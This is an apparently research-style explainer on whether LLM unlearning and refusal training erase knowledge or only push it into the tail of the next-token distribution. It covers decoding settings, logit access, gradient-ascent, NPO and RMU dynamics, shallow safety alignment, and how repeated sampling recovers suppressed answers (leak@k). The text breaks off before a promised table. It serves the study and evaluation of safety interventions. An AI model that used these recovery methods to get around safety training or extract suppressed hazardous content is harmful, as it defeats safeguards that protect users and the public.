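# Information left in the tail of the next-token distribution after safety interventions

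## Output probabilities, safety interventions and levels of access

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure picks one. Developers use several kinds of further training to stop a model from producing certain content, such as private data, copyrighted passages or instructions for making weapons. This training changes the probabilities, but its effect on the information behind them is less clear. When a model stops producing some content, that content may be gone, or it may remain in the model with its tokens ranked lower, in the long tail of options that are almost never picked in ordinary use.

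An intervention removes content if the model no longer encodes it in a recoverable form, and suppresses it if the model still encodes it but has stopped producing it. Kaleem (2026) argues in *Compared to What?* that we cannot tell which happened by observing a model's answers. In a survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) add an intermediate category, in which training weakens the internal trace without erasing it. They reserve "true forgetting" for a model equivalent to one that never had the data in its training set, and none of the methods they reviewed achieves this. A comparison model trained the same way but without the unwanted data is a never-taught model, which papers also call the oracle or the retrained reference.

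### From logits to probabilities

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, lay out the computation. The network's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector *h*. An output matrix holds one row of learned weights, *w*, for each token in the vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Multiplying a token's row by the hidden vector gives that token's raw score, its logit:

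$$u_i = w_i^\top h$$

The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. The odds between any two tokens depend only on the logits of those two tokens.

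In a simple example, a model with a vocabulary of five cities completes a sentence about where a novelist was born. Its logits are 4 for Paris, 3 for London, 1 for Rome, 0 for Cairo and −2 for Oslo. An intervention then subtracts 10 from the logit for Paris and leaves the others unchanged.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Logit after penalty | Probability after penalty | Log-probability after penalty |
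|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 0.695 | −6 | 0.0001 | −9.2 |
| London | 3 | 0.256 | 3 | 0.839 | −0.18 |
| Rome | 1 | 0.035 | 1 | 0.114 | −2.18 |
| Cairo | 0 | 0.013 | 0 | 0.042 | −3.18 |
| Oslo | −2 | 0.002 | −2 | 0.006 | −5.18 |

Paris drops from rank 1 to rank 5. The other cities' probabilities rise in proportion, so London is still 7.4 times as likely as Rome. Someone reading the model's text would conclude that the model represents London as the novelist's birthplace. But the hidden vector and the output matrix are unchanged, and adding 10 back to Paris's logit restores the original answer.

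Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, ran this intervention on real models. They taught small open models a set of invented facts, then subtracted 10 from the logits of the answers, leaving the knowledge intact. In 12 of 45 combinations of model and random seed, the altered model passed all of their tests that used only outputs. In these cases, the fixed penalty happened to bring the answer's probability close to what a model never taught the facts would give it.

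The last column of the table is in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A log-probability *x* corresponds to a probability of *e* to the power *x*. Every 2.3 nats is a factor of ten, so −2.3 nats is a probability of 0.1, −4.6 is 0.01, and −9.2 is 0.0001. A uniform guess over 50,000 tokens is −10.8 nats. Kaleem measured an average of −9.0 nats, roughly 1 in 8,100, for the correct birth city in copies of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that had never seen the people in question. A log-probability around −9 is therefore not a sign of suppression by itself, because that model gives about the same value when it never learned the fact. This makes the comparison with never-taught copies important.

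Most real answers are several tokens long. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier tokens, so the log-probabilities add. Suppose a two-token name scores −9.2 nats on its first token and −0.1 on its second. The total is −9.3, and nearly all the suppression is on the first token. The total alone cannot distinguish this case from one where the model can't predict either token.

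### Decoding settings

Decoding is the procedure that picks a token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so it hides every lower-ranked one, however close their probabilities are. Raising the logit for London from its original 3 to 4.1 makes a greedy decoder answer London every time, even though Paris still has a probability of 0.46. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, describe a related case they call the "illusion of forgetting", in which the model starts answering wrongly under greedy decoding but gives the supposedly forgotten answer the same probability as before.

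Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. After the penalty, Paris would turn up about once in 9,700 draws. Most systems also apply a temperature *t*, a number that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/t}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/t}}$$

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and a temperature above 1 flattens it, but neither changes the ranking of the tokens. At *t* = 2, the probability of the penalised token "Paris" rises from 0.0001 to 0.0066, or about once in 150 draws. At *t* = 0.5, it falls to around 15 in a billion.

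Many systems then cut off the tail. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that sampling from GPT-2's full distribution gave incoherent text. They blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that were each improbable but together were sampled too often. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Their proposal, top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both methods rescale the remaining tokens' probabilities to add up to 1 and give all other tokens a probability of zero.

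A suppressed answer that falls below the cut-off can never be sampled. With *p* = 0.9, the penalised example keeps only London and Rome, so Paris never appears, however many samples are drawn. Temperature can also change which tokens survive the cut. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) explains that top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because rescaling does not change their order, whereas top-p depends on the probabilities themselves. If a temperature of 2 is applied before the cut, top-p at 0.9 also keeps Cairo but still excludes Paris. A report that an answer did not appear in many samples therefore means little unless it gives the temperature and the cut-off.

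### Interventions and benchmarks

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples paired with suitable replies. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe it as the primary safeguard against malicious use and point out that adversarial prompts can get around it. They argue for unlearning as a further layer because a model without the hazardous knowledge cannot reveal it even when someone breaks its refusals, but this argument holds only if unlearning removes the knowledge.

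Unlearning starts from a forget set of text the model should lose and a retain set of text it should keep. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, define the target as a model trained on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would produce this model by definition, but it usually costs too much for large models, so practical methods adjust the already trained model.

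- Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse, changing the weights so as to make the forget text less likely. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, were among the first to apply it to large language models.
- Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with normal training on the retain set, to protect the model's other abilities.
- Negative preference optimisation (NPO), from Zhang and colleagues, treats each forget-set answer as a rejected response and lowers its probability relative to the original model. The push fades as the answer becomes unlikely, which slows the collapse into gibberish that they observed with gradient ascent.
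- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues developed, works on the network's internal activations. It pushes the activations for forget text off course and holds those for retain text near their original values.
- Model editing, with methods such as ROME and MEMIT, locates the weights behind a particular factual association and rewrites them.
- A plain penalty on chosen logits, as in the five-city example, involves no training at all.

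These methods affect the logits differently, and only RMU and model editing directly target the model's internals. Maini and colleagues also tested an unlearning method similar to refusal training, in which they trained the model to answer forget-set questions with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer".

Three benchmarks recur in this research. TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. A model learns all of them and must then forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses news articles and the Harry Potter books, and scores a model on six criteria, including verbatim recall and how useful the model remains. WMDP, from Li and colleagues, uses several thousand four-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

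How easily a researcher can make a comparison model that was never taught the material depends on the benchmark. TOFU uses invented authors, so the researcher only needs a short fine-tuning run on the authors not selected for removal. WMDP tests knowledge that models learn from their original training data, so a true comparison model would have to be trained from the start.

### Levels of access

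How much of the tail a tester can see depends on what the developer hands over. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, arrange access as a ladder in which each rung includes the ones below: the reply text, then the probabilities of words, then the hidden layers, starting from the one nearest the output. For questions about the tail it helps to split the probability rung in two, because many programming interfaces (APIs) return only the top few tokens. In the five-city example after the penalty, the levels look like this:

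| Level of access | What the tester receives | What it reveals about Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The tokens that the decoder picks | Nearly always another city; Paris about once in 9,700 draws, or never if the decoder cuts off the tail |
| Top-k log-probabilities, with *k* = 2 | London at −0.18 and Rome at −2.18 | Paris is missing; at most it holds the leftover probability of 0.048 |
| Full logits | All five scores | Paris at −6, in last place |
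| Hidden states | The vectors inside the network | The vector is unchanged, and the output matrix still turns it into a logit of 4 for Paris |
| Weights | The whole model, open to changes | The tester can delete the penalty or train the model further |

The bottom two rows make the tester's job look easier than it usually is. A penalty alone doesn't change the hidden vector, but methods that retrain the network generally do. Researchers then need tools such as the logit lens, which applies the final output layer to the hidden vectors of earlier layers.

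Full logits and a complete list of log-probabilities are almost equally useful. A log-probability is the logit minus the same constant for every token, so ranks and gaps are identical. Truncating the list, however, loses information. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares a model's output scores before and after fine-tuning, uses only ranks, so it works with either kind of score. It has the most difficulty when an API returns only about five tokens per step and the two models' lists barely overlap.

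Papers often group these levels into "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box", but they use "grey-box" in different ways. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count log-probabilities, logits, some internal activations and even fine-tuning as grey-box access. Shankar and colleagues use the term for an attacker who knows facts about the model, such as its architecture or that it went through unlearning, but who need not see any scores. A claim that a method resists grey-box attack could mean either, so it is safer to name the outputs the attacker can see.

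Charnock and colleagues consider precision the main benefit of log-probabilities, because an evaluator can read a distribution directly instead of estimating it from samples. For the penalised "Paris", one query with full logits gives a probability that would otherwise take tens of thousands of samples to estimate precisely. They also note a risk to the developer that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, and companies differ in what they release.

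More access to a model does not guarantee a better result. Goyal and colleagues trained small detectors to spot lies by four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, giving the detectors different levels of access. Access to one hidden layer helped a great deal, but further layers added little, and more access did not always improve detection of kinds of lie that were absent from the detectors' training. Lie detection is a different task from recovering suppressed facts, but there too, extra numbers are plausibly useful only to someone who knows how to interpret them.

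### Confirming an answer and finding one

"Recovering knowledge" is used for two tasks whose results are easy to confuse: confirming, where the tester already has the answer and checks whether the model still favours it, and finding, where the tester doesn't have the answer and tries to get it from the model.

Confirming takes very little access. Kaleem's simplest check needs only the probability that the model assigns to the correct city, compared with the probability from a model that was never taught the fact. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) includes another common measure, exact memorisation, in which the tester feeds in the known answer token by token and counts how often the model's top prediction matches the next token. This gives the model the correct preceding tokens at every step, which a user without the answer could not do. Lee and colleagues also include a confirming test in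 MUSE, which uses the model's loss on a known text (the average negative log-probability of its tokens) to judge whether the text was in the training data. Both abnormally high and abnormally low losses count as leaks.

Finding concealed information looks more like the set-up in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), where an auditor must guess what a model has learned to conceal. One of the models acts on the user's gender but won't admit knowing it when asked. Methods that read the model's internals picked up strong signals of the right answer during the refusal.

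Many experiments fall in between, because the tester has a shortlist. Kaleem's behavioural test takes the most likely of 12 cities, so a random guess is right one time in 12, and WMDP has four options, so a random guess is right one time in four. A suppressed answer that is still more probable than three alternatives may rank far down the full vocabulary. A token with probability *p* ranks no lower than 1/*p*, since the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so a token at −9.2 nats could have any rank down to about 9,900. A tester who has the answer can look up its probability directly, but someone without it faces thousands of candidates for a single token. Longer answers have far more candidates. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10^94 different sequences of 20 tokens.

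Confirming has its own weakness because it usually checks only one wording. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with an impolite persona reproduced less of the reference text after unlearning but was still impolite in other words. Yao and colleagues saw something similar with gradient ascent on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. After about 200 batches, the loss on the unwanted responses had passed 60, which implies a near-zero probability for those exact responses, yet the model still gave harmful replies. It stopped only after about 1,000 batches, when it answered the harmful prompts with only blank space.

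## How training pushes unwanted answers down the ranking

A fixed penalty changes one logit and leaves the rest of the model alone. Training adjusts the weights to make chosen examples more or less likely, and the softmax formula determines which logits this pushes and how hard. The log-probability of a token *y* is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total:

$$\log p_y = u_y - \log \sum_k e^{u_k}$$

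Differentiating with respect to the logit of any token *j* gives

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial u_j} = \mathbf{1}[j=y] - p_j$$

A step of ordinary training on an answer *y* raises its logit by η(1 − p_y), where η is the step size and p_y is the answer's current probability, and lowers the logit of every other token *j* by ηp_j. Gradient ascent on the loss instead lowers the answer's logit by η(1 − p_y) and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability.

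This account is simplified because it treats each logit as something training can move separately, when in fact all the logits depend on shared weights. It still explains much of what researchers have measured.

### Gradient ascent on the five cities

Here is what happens when gradient ascent with a step size of 1 targets Paris in the earlier example:

| Steps taken | Paris | London | Rome | Cairo | Oslo |
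|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.0017 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.370 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.0019 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.553 | 0.043 | 0.015 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.779 | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.981 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

In the first step, the logit for Paris falls by 0.305 and the logit for London rises by 0.256, while Oslo's rises by only 0.002. London gains 94 per cent of the probability that Paris loses, compared with 84 per cent under the fixed penalty. From the third step on, Rome, Cairo and Oslo also lose probability, because their logits rise much more slowly than London's.

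The push on Paris grows from 0.305 in the first step to more than 0.99 in the sixth, and it never fades. After eight steps Paris is in last place at −11 nats, and each further step lowers it by about 2 more. Zhang and colleagues blame this constant push for the collapse they saw in models trained with gradient ascent, since an example that the model has already unlearned keeps moving the weights at full strength. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the process sends the model along a new path rather than reversing the original training, and that it leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

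Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call the rich-get-richer pattern the "squeezing effect". They proved for a simple classifier that pushing one label down always raises the most likely of the others. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked or the lowered label was already unlikely. They then looked for it in language models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters during direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that raises a preferred answer and lowers a rejected one. Every type of answer they tracked became less likely, even the preferred ones. The lost probability went to the model's top choices, and the log-probability of the sequence made of the top token at each position rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. *SPS* (2026) extends the derivation from single tokens to whole sequences.

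The effect of unlearning depends heavily on the second most likely answer, which in a real model is often the same fact in other words. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected alternative answers to TOFU questions from the original model, grouped them by likelihood and tracked each group during unlearning. Gradient ascent and NPO both began by making the most likely group more likely, and those answers were also the closest in meaning to the forbidden ones. Gradient ascent later made this group less likely too, and in one example the model ended up repeating the word "always". NPO kept the group's likelihood high. In one NPO example, the original answer said that an invented author writes her books in English to reach a global audience. Unlearning cut the probability of that sentence from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still revealed the language, answering,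 "She mainly writes in English."

### Objectives that fade, flatten or scramble

NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent step by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{\beta d}}$$

Here *p* is the current probability of the whole answer, *p*_ref is its probability in the original model, *d* is how far *p* has fallen below *p*_ref, in nats, and β is a setting the developer chooses. The weight *W* starts at 1, so the first step is identical to gradient ascent. A tenfold fall in probability reduces the weight to 0.18 if β is 1, but only to 0.89 if β is 0.1. In the five-city example with β at 1, eight steps of NPO leave Paris at 0.036 and still in second place. Zhang and colleagues proved for logistic regression that the distance a model drifts grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO.

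Because the weight depends on the whole answer, suppressing one token can nearly stop training on the others. Suppose a 20-token answer loses 9 nats of log-probability on its first token and nothing on the other 19. With β at 1, the weight drops to about 0.0002 and training nearly stops for all 20 tokens, even though the other 19 are still as likely as before when the first is given. Weighted gradient ascent, one of the baselines that Li, Wang and colleagues tested, avoids this by weighting each token by its own current probability.

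A different approach gives the model a target distribution *t* to imitate on the forget set. Each logit then moves by η(*t*_j − *p*_j). If the target spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary, the logit of every token with above-average probability falls, and the logit of every token with below-average probability rises. For the five cities, the first step is −0.495 for Paris, −0.056 for London and +0.198 for Oslo, and the steps shrink toward zero as the distribution flattens. The gap between any two logits narrows at a rate set by the difference between their probabilities. At this step size the gap never changes sign, so Paris stays at rank 1 even as its probability falls to almost exactly one in five. A tester who looked only at the probabilities would find almost no sign of the answer, although it is still ranked first.

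Yao and colleagues added a loss that pairs each harmful prompt with randomly mismatched responses, which amounts to a target averaged over those responses. Zhang and colleagues tried an extreme case in a small two-class experiment, where they replaced the labels in the forget set with coin flips. Within 1,200 steps, every method they compared except this one came very close to the retrained model's predictions on the forget set. This is probably because a model trained without the forget data still favours one class, so a flat distribution is itself unusual. Li, Wang and colleagues flatten the distribution more selectively by penalising the model's own most likely alternatives along with the original answer. In their tests, both became steadily less likely.

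RMU sets no target for the logits. If training shifts the final hidden vector *h* by an amount δ, each token's logit changes by

$$\Delta u_i = w_i^\top \delta$$

RMU shifts the activations in an earlier layer, and the later layers transform that shift before it reaches the output. The resulting change in a token's logit has no particular connection with how likely the token was, so the old answer could land almost anywhere in the ranking. In the WMDP tests by Li, Wang and colleagues on Zephyr-7B, an open model, RMU cut accuracy on the biology questions from 64 to 29 per cent, close to chance. The score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 58 to 55. NPO cut biology accuracy to 27 per cent but lowered the MMLU score to 44. These four-choice scores do not show where the correct answer ranks in the full vocabulary.

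### Refusal training

Refusal training works in the opposite direction, since it raises the tokens of a refusal and lets the softmax push everything else down. Suppose that a model's first token in reply to some request is "Here" with probability 0.60, "First" with 0.25, "The" with 0.10 and "Sorry" with 0.05. Five training steps on "Sorry", again with a step size of 1, give these results:

| First token | Probability before | Probability after | Rank before | Rank after |
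|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.05 | 0.79 | 4 | 1 |
| Here | 0.60 | 0.089 | 1 | 2 |
| First | 0.25 | 0.073 | 2 | 3 |
| The | 0.10 | 0.047 | 3 | 4 |

The training step lowers "Here" the most because "Here" had the most probability. This narrows the gap between "Here" and "First" without changing their order. As "Sorry" approaches certainty, the updates to all the tokens shrink, and "Here" ends up ranked directly below "Sorry". Training on refusals also includes no examples of what should follow "Here", so in this simplified picture the distribution after "Here" doesn't change.

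Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in real models. They measured the KL divergence between safety-tuned models and their base versions, which had no safety tuning. KL divergence is the average difference, in nats, between the log-probabilities that two models give to the next token. Over harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later for both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of its replies to the same instructions. Such an opening prevented most harmful replies even without safety tuning. The base Llama model gave harmful replies to 68.6 per cent of the instructions, but to only 2.1 per cent when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot".

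The gradient formula suggests why the later tokens change so little. The step on a refusal token is η(1 − *p*), and after "I cannot" a base model already assigns high probability to something like "fulfill your request". In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove that the gradients from later positions are close to zero if the base model gives each later token a probability close to 1. Their measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B support a weaker version of this claim. The probability of the next refusal token rises sharply after the opening and then levels off, but they have to argue that values of around 0.5 are high for open-ended text. At 0.5 the step is half its maximum, so the later positions still get a fair amount of training.

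Other explanations may account for the rest. Qi and colleagues point out that people don't naturally write examples in which a reply starts harmful and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that would be penalized. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives the structure of the training loss as the cause, because early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive more of the gradient.

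### Tuned models compared with their base models

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made the first large comparison of rankings in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding and looked up each chosen token in the base model's ranking for the same position. The base model ranked 77.7 per cent of the tokens first and 92.2 per cent in its top three. Across three pairs of models, the base model ranked only 5 to 7 per cent of tokens lower than third. Many of these tokens related to style or refusal, such as "However" and "cannot", and the differences between the models shrank as the answer went on.

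Later work repeats the measurement for other kinds of training. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports almost the same figures for supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems, with the base model ranking 78.9 per cent of tokens first and 5.5 per cent below third. It reports smaller changes for reinforcement learning. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused smaller changes than supervised fine-tuning.

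The most detailed study is *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, which covers reinforcement learning for mathematics on Qwen2.5-32B. Training barely changed the next-token distribution at more than 83 per cent of positions with one recipe, and at more than 98 per cent with another. Where the distribution did change, the tuned model's top token was already in the base model's top three in over 80 or 90 per cent of cases, depending on the recipe. Changing a few tokens can change the whole answer. With one recipe, replacing fewer than 4 per cent of the base model's tokens with the tuned model's choices raised its accuracy on a competition from 8 per cent to above 25 per cent, matching the tuned model.

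All of this concerns reasoning, and most of the lookups show only that the tuned model's choices already ranked near the top in the base model. Finding suppressed content requires the reverse lookup, which checks where the base model's choices rank in the tuned model. *Sparse but Critical* comes closest, because it also measured the overlap between the two models' lists of top candidates, which is the same in both directions. For lists of two or more tokens, the overlap at the divergent positions was above 80 per cent on average for one recipe and slightly lower for the other. That fits the derivation, in which displaced tokens stay near the top, but none of these papers tested it on refusals.

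Research on safety training from 2026 partly confirms the early-token picture. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its base model on harmful questions and isolates 50 "safety tokens" whose probabilities differ most. Two newer methods produce a different profile:

- *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request before it commits to a decision. The divergence caused by this training spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.
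- *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports a divergence from the base model that stays high along the whole response on safety data and low on general data.

Shallow change therefore results from common training recipes, and developers can avoid it. But a high KL divergence only shows that two distributions differ. A model that writes its refusals in a new style at every position would also have a high divergence, even with the unwanted continuation still ranked second.

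### Shared parameters

Real training changes weights, and the same weights produce the logits of every token for every prompt. The output layer alone is enough to break the simple rule. If gradient ascent moves only the hidden vector, a small step changes the logit of token *i* by

$$\Delta u_i = -\eta\, w_i^\top (w_y - \bar{w}), \qquad \bar{w} = \sum_j p_j w_j$$

When training pushes an answer down, it also pushes down any token whose output row *w* resembles the answer's row, even if that token was the likely runner-up. For example, if the answer is Paris and London's row is close enough to Paris's, London falls too and the probability moves to other tokens.

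Ren and Sutherland's full decomposition adds a term for how strongly an update on one prompt and answer affects another. In their DPO experiments, rephrasings of a rejected answer also became less likely, though more slowly than the answer itself. This works against the squeezing effect, and we can't tell from the derivation alone which effect is stronger for a given paraphrase. Their analysis also assumes small steps and relative influences that stay fairly stable during training, and these assumptions may not hold over long runs of gradient ascent.

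The side effects reach unrelated prompts. Yao and colleagues found that gradient ascent on harmful prompts could also make their model answer ordinary questions with nonsense. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage to Llama-2-7B-Chat with KnowUnDo, a benchmark of questions about private information. NPO combined with training on the retain set reduced the share of retained knowledge that the model could express from 98 to 45 per cent.

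Their figures also show that the end state is hard to predict. On KnowUnDo's forget set, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, fell from 8.6 to 1.5, which is typical of repetitive text. On TOFU, the same method raised it from 17 to more than ten million.

### Traces to expect

The simplest prediction is that an answer suppressed by refusal training or a short run of NPO sits a few places below the top, often in second place. A tester could see it in a short list of the top candidates. For a refusal, the tester would look at the candidates for the first few tokens of the reply.

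Prolonged gradient ascent should push the answer much further down, eventually below its level in a model that never learned it. Kaleem's never-taught models averaged about −9 nats. An answer at −30 nats would be almost impossible to sample, but the gap would show that training had targeted it. A short list of top candidates would not include the answer, so it would not reveal the gap.

A flattening objective should leave many tokens with similar, low probabilities. The old answer may keep a tiny lead, although shared weights can easily erase it. RMU could produce a similar spread in which the old answer has no lead, and a tester could then learn little about it from the output scores, even if the earlier layers still encoded it.

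## What repeated sampling recovers

A user who sees only text can look past a model's top answer by asking the same question many times. If each sampled answer has a probability *p* of containing the suppressed content, the chance that at least one of *k* answers contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

When *p* is 1 per cent, a greedy decoder may never produce the content, but it has a 72 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 128 samples and a 95 per cent chance in 300. Sampling is much less useful deep in the tail. The penalised "Paris" from the five-city example, with a probability of about 1 in 9,700, has only a 1.3 per cent chance of appearing in 128 samples.

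### Bounds on the chance of a leak

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed the first formal framework for judging a model by its samples instead of one greedy answer. For each prompt, they sample *n* answers, score each one for leakage, and compute an upper limit on the chance that the next answer leaks, with a 1 per cent risk (α) that the limit is too low.

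For a yes-or-no score they use the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard confidence limit for a proportion. If none of the *n* answers leaks, it reduces to

$$1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

With their usual 1,024 samples, this is 0.45 per cent. That is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because a model that leaks at that rate has a 44 per cent chance of leaking at least once in 128 samples.

Some scores are graded, such as the share of the true answer's words that appear in the response. For these scores, the bound comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far an observed distribution can differ from the true one. The bound adds a margin of √(ln(1/α)/(2*n*)) to the observed share of responses that score above a chosen value. At 1,024 samples the margin is 4.7 percentage points, so for rare leaks this bound is about ten times looser than the yes-or-no bound.

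They applied the yes-or-no bound to a version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, counting an answer as a leak if it contained the right keyword. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten the books, but the bound was above 10 per cent for 38 per cent of the questions. With 1,024 samples, a bound of 10 per cent means that roughly 8 per cent of the sampled answers leaked. They sampled with top-p set to 0.9, so the figures exclude any tokens below that cut-off, and the guarantee holds only for that decoder.

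On TOFU, some unlearned versions of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, gave greedy answers to a question that scored the same, but their 1,024 sampled answers were spread very differently. Refusals had a similar problem. On harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, three open models gave more toxic answers on average under sampling than under greedy decoding.

Their remedy is to make the model's answers less varied. They add the entropy of each next-token distribution on the forget set to the NPO loss:

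$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Minimising the entropy *H* concentrates the probability on a few tokens, while a small term with the opposite sign preserves variety on the retain set. The method also sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's average confidence in its top tokens exceeds 0.9. Minimising entropy and setting the temperature to zero both make sampled answers resemble the greedy one, so a user can find less by sampling. But neither necessarily removes the information from the model, and a tester with full logits might still find the old answer below the top token.

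### The leak@k measure

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage by the worst of several answers. Its results show why an average is not enough. On TOFU, NPO's average leakage was 19.0 per cent under greedy decoding and 20.5 per cent under sampling. The average barely changed because two shifts nearly cancelled out. Questions that were safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7 per cent of samples, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4 per cent.

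They define leak@k as the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers:

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

Each *S* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the true answer a response reveals. One could sample exactly *k* answers and take the highest score, which is correct on average but noisy. Their estimator instead samples a larger number *n* and averages the highest score over every possible subset of *k*. For a yes-or-no score with *c* leaks among the *n* answers, this gives

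$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of subsets that contain no leak. For example, five samples with one leak form ten pairs, six of which have no leak, so the estimate of leak@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. For graded scores, the estimate is the average of the highest score in each subset. Four samples scoring 0, 0, 0.5 and 1 form six pairs, whose highest scores are 0 once, 0.5 twice and 1 three times, so the estimate is 0.67. The estimator is unbiased because each subset is a set of *k* independent draws.

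Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and reported leak@*k* for *k* up to 128. The estimate for a single question is coarse, since no leaks in 200 answers gives a leak@128 of 0 and one leak gives 0.64. Averaging over TOFU's 400 forget-set questions removes most of the noise. When they repeated the whole evaluation 25 times on one model, the standard deviation at *k* = 128 was below 0.01.

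They tested three combinations of benchmark and model, with a different way of scoring each:

- For TOFU they used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and a separate language model judged whether each response implied the true answer.
- For the news part of MUSE they used Llama-2-7B and measured how many words of the short true answer appeared in the response.
- For the biology questions in WMDP they used Zephyr-7B, and scored both the chosen option and free-form answers.

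Scholten and colleagues used word overlap to score their TOFU results, so those scores partly measure whether the model has kept the style of the answers. On TOFU, a response that named fantasy instead of historical fiction as an author's genre scored 0.8 for word overlap, although the only fact in it was wrong.

### Which decoding settings and tokens matter

Reisizadeh and colleagues varied temperature and top-p between 0 and 1, and top-p had the larger effect. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with more samples at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.2, but it grew clearly at a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 1. It barely grew in the first case because a top-p of 0.2 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding at any temperature.

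The second result suggests that answers leaking at such a low temperature diverge from the greedy answer at a token very close to the top. A temperature of 0.2 multiplies every gap between logits by five, so a token 1 nat behind the top token has odds of about 1 in 150 and will probably appear in 128 samples, whereas a token 2 nats behind has odds of about 1 in 22,000. Such small gaps fit the prediction that NPO leaves many suppressed answers just below first place.

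Once a model samples one unlikely token, the rest of a suppressed answer can become likely. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 500 answers per question from an unlearned model on MUSE and examined the ones that leaked. One question asked for the price of a driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave the correct first digit a probability of 0.18, but the probabilities of later tokens rose to 0.64 and then 0.86. NPO's weighting would produce this pattern, because it can suppress the first token while barely changing the rest. However, this example involves only two leaking answers, and the last digits of a price are easy to guess.

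### A never-taught model also leaks

The table below shows the TOFU results at temperature 1 and top-p 1. The last column is the average score on questions about the authors the model should remember. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that sets a priority between forgetting and retaining, and PMC repeatedly trains a model on its own answers, selected by a preference model.

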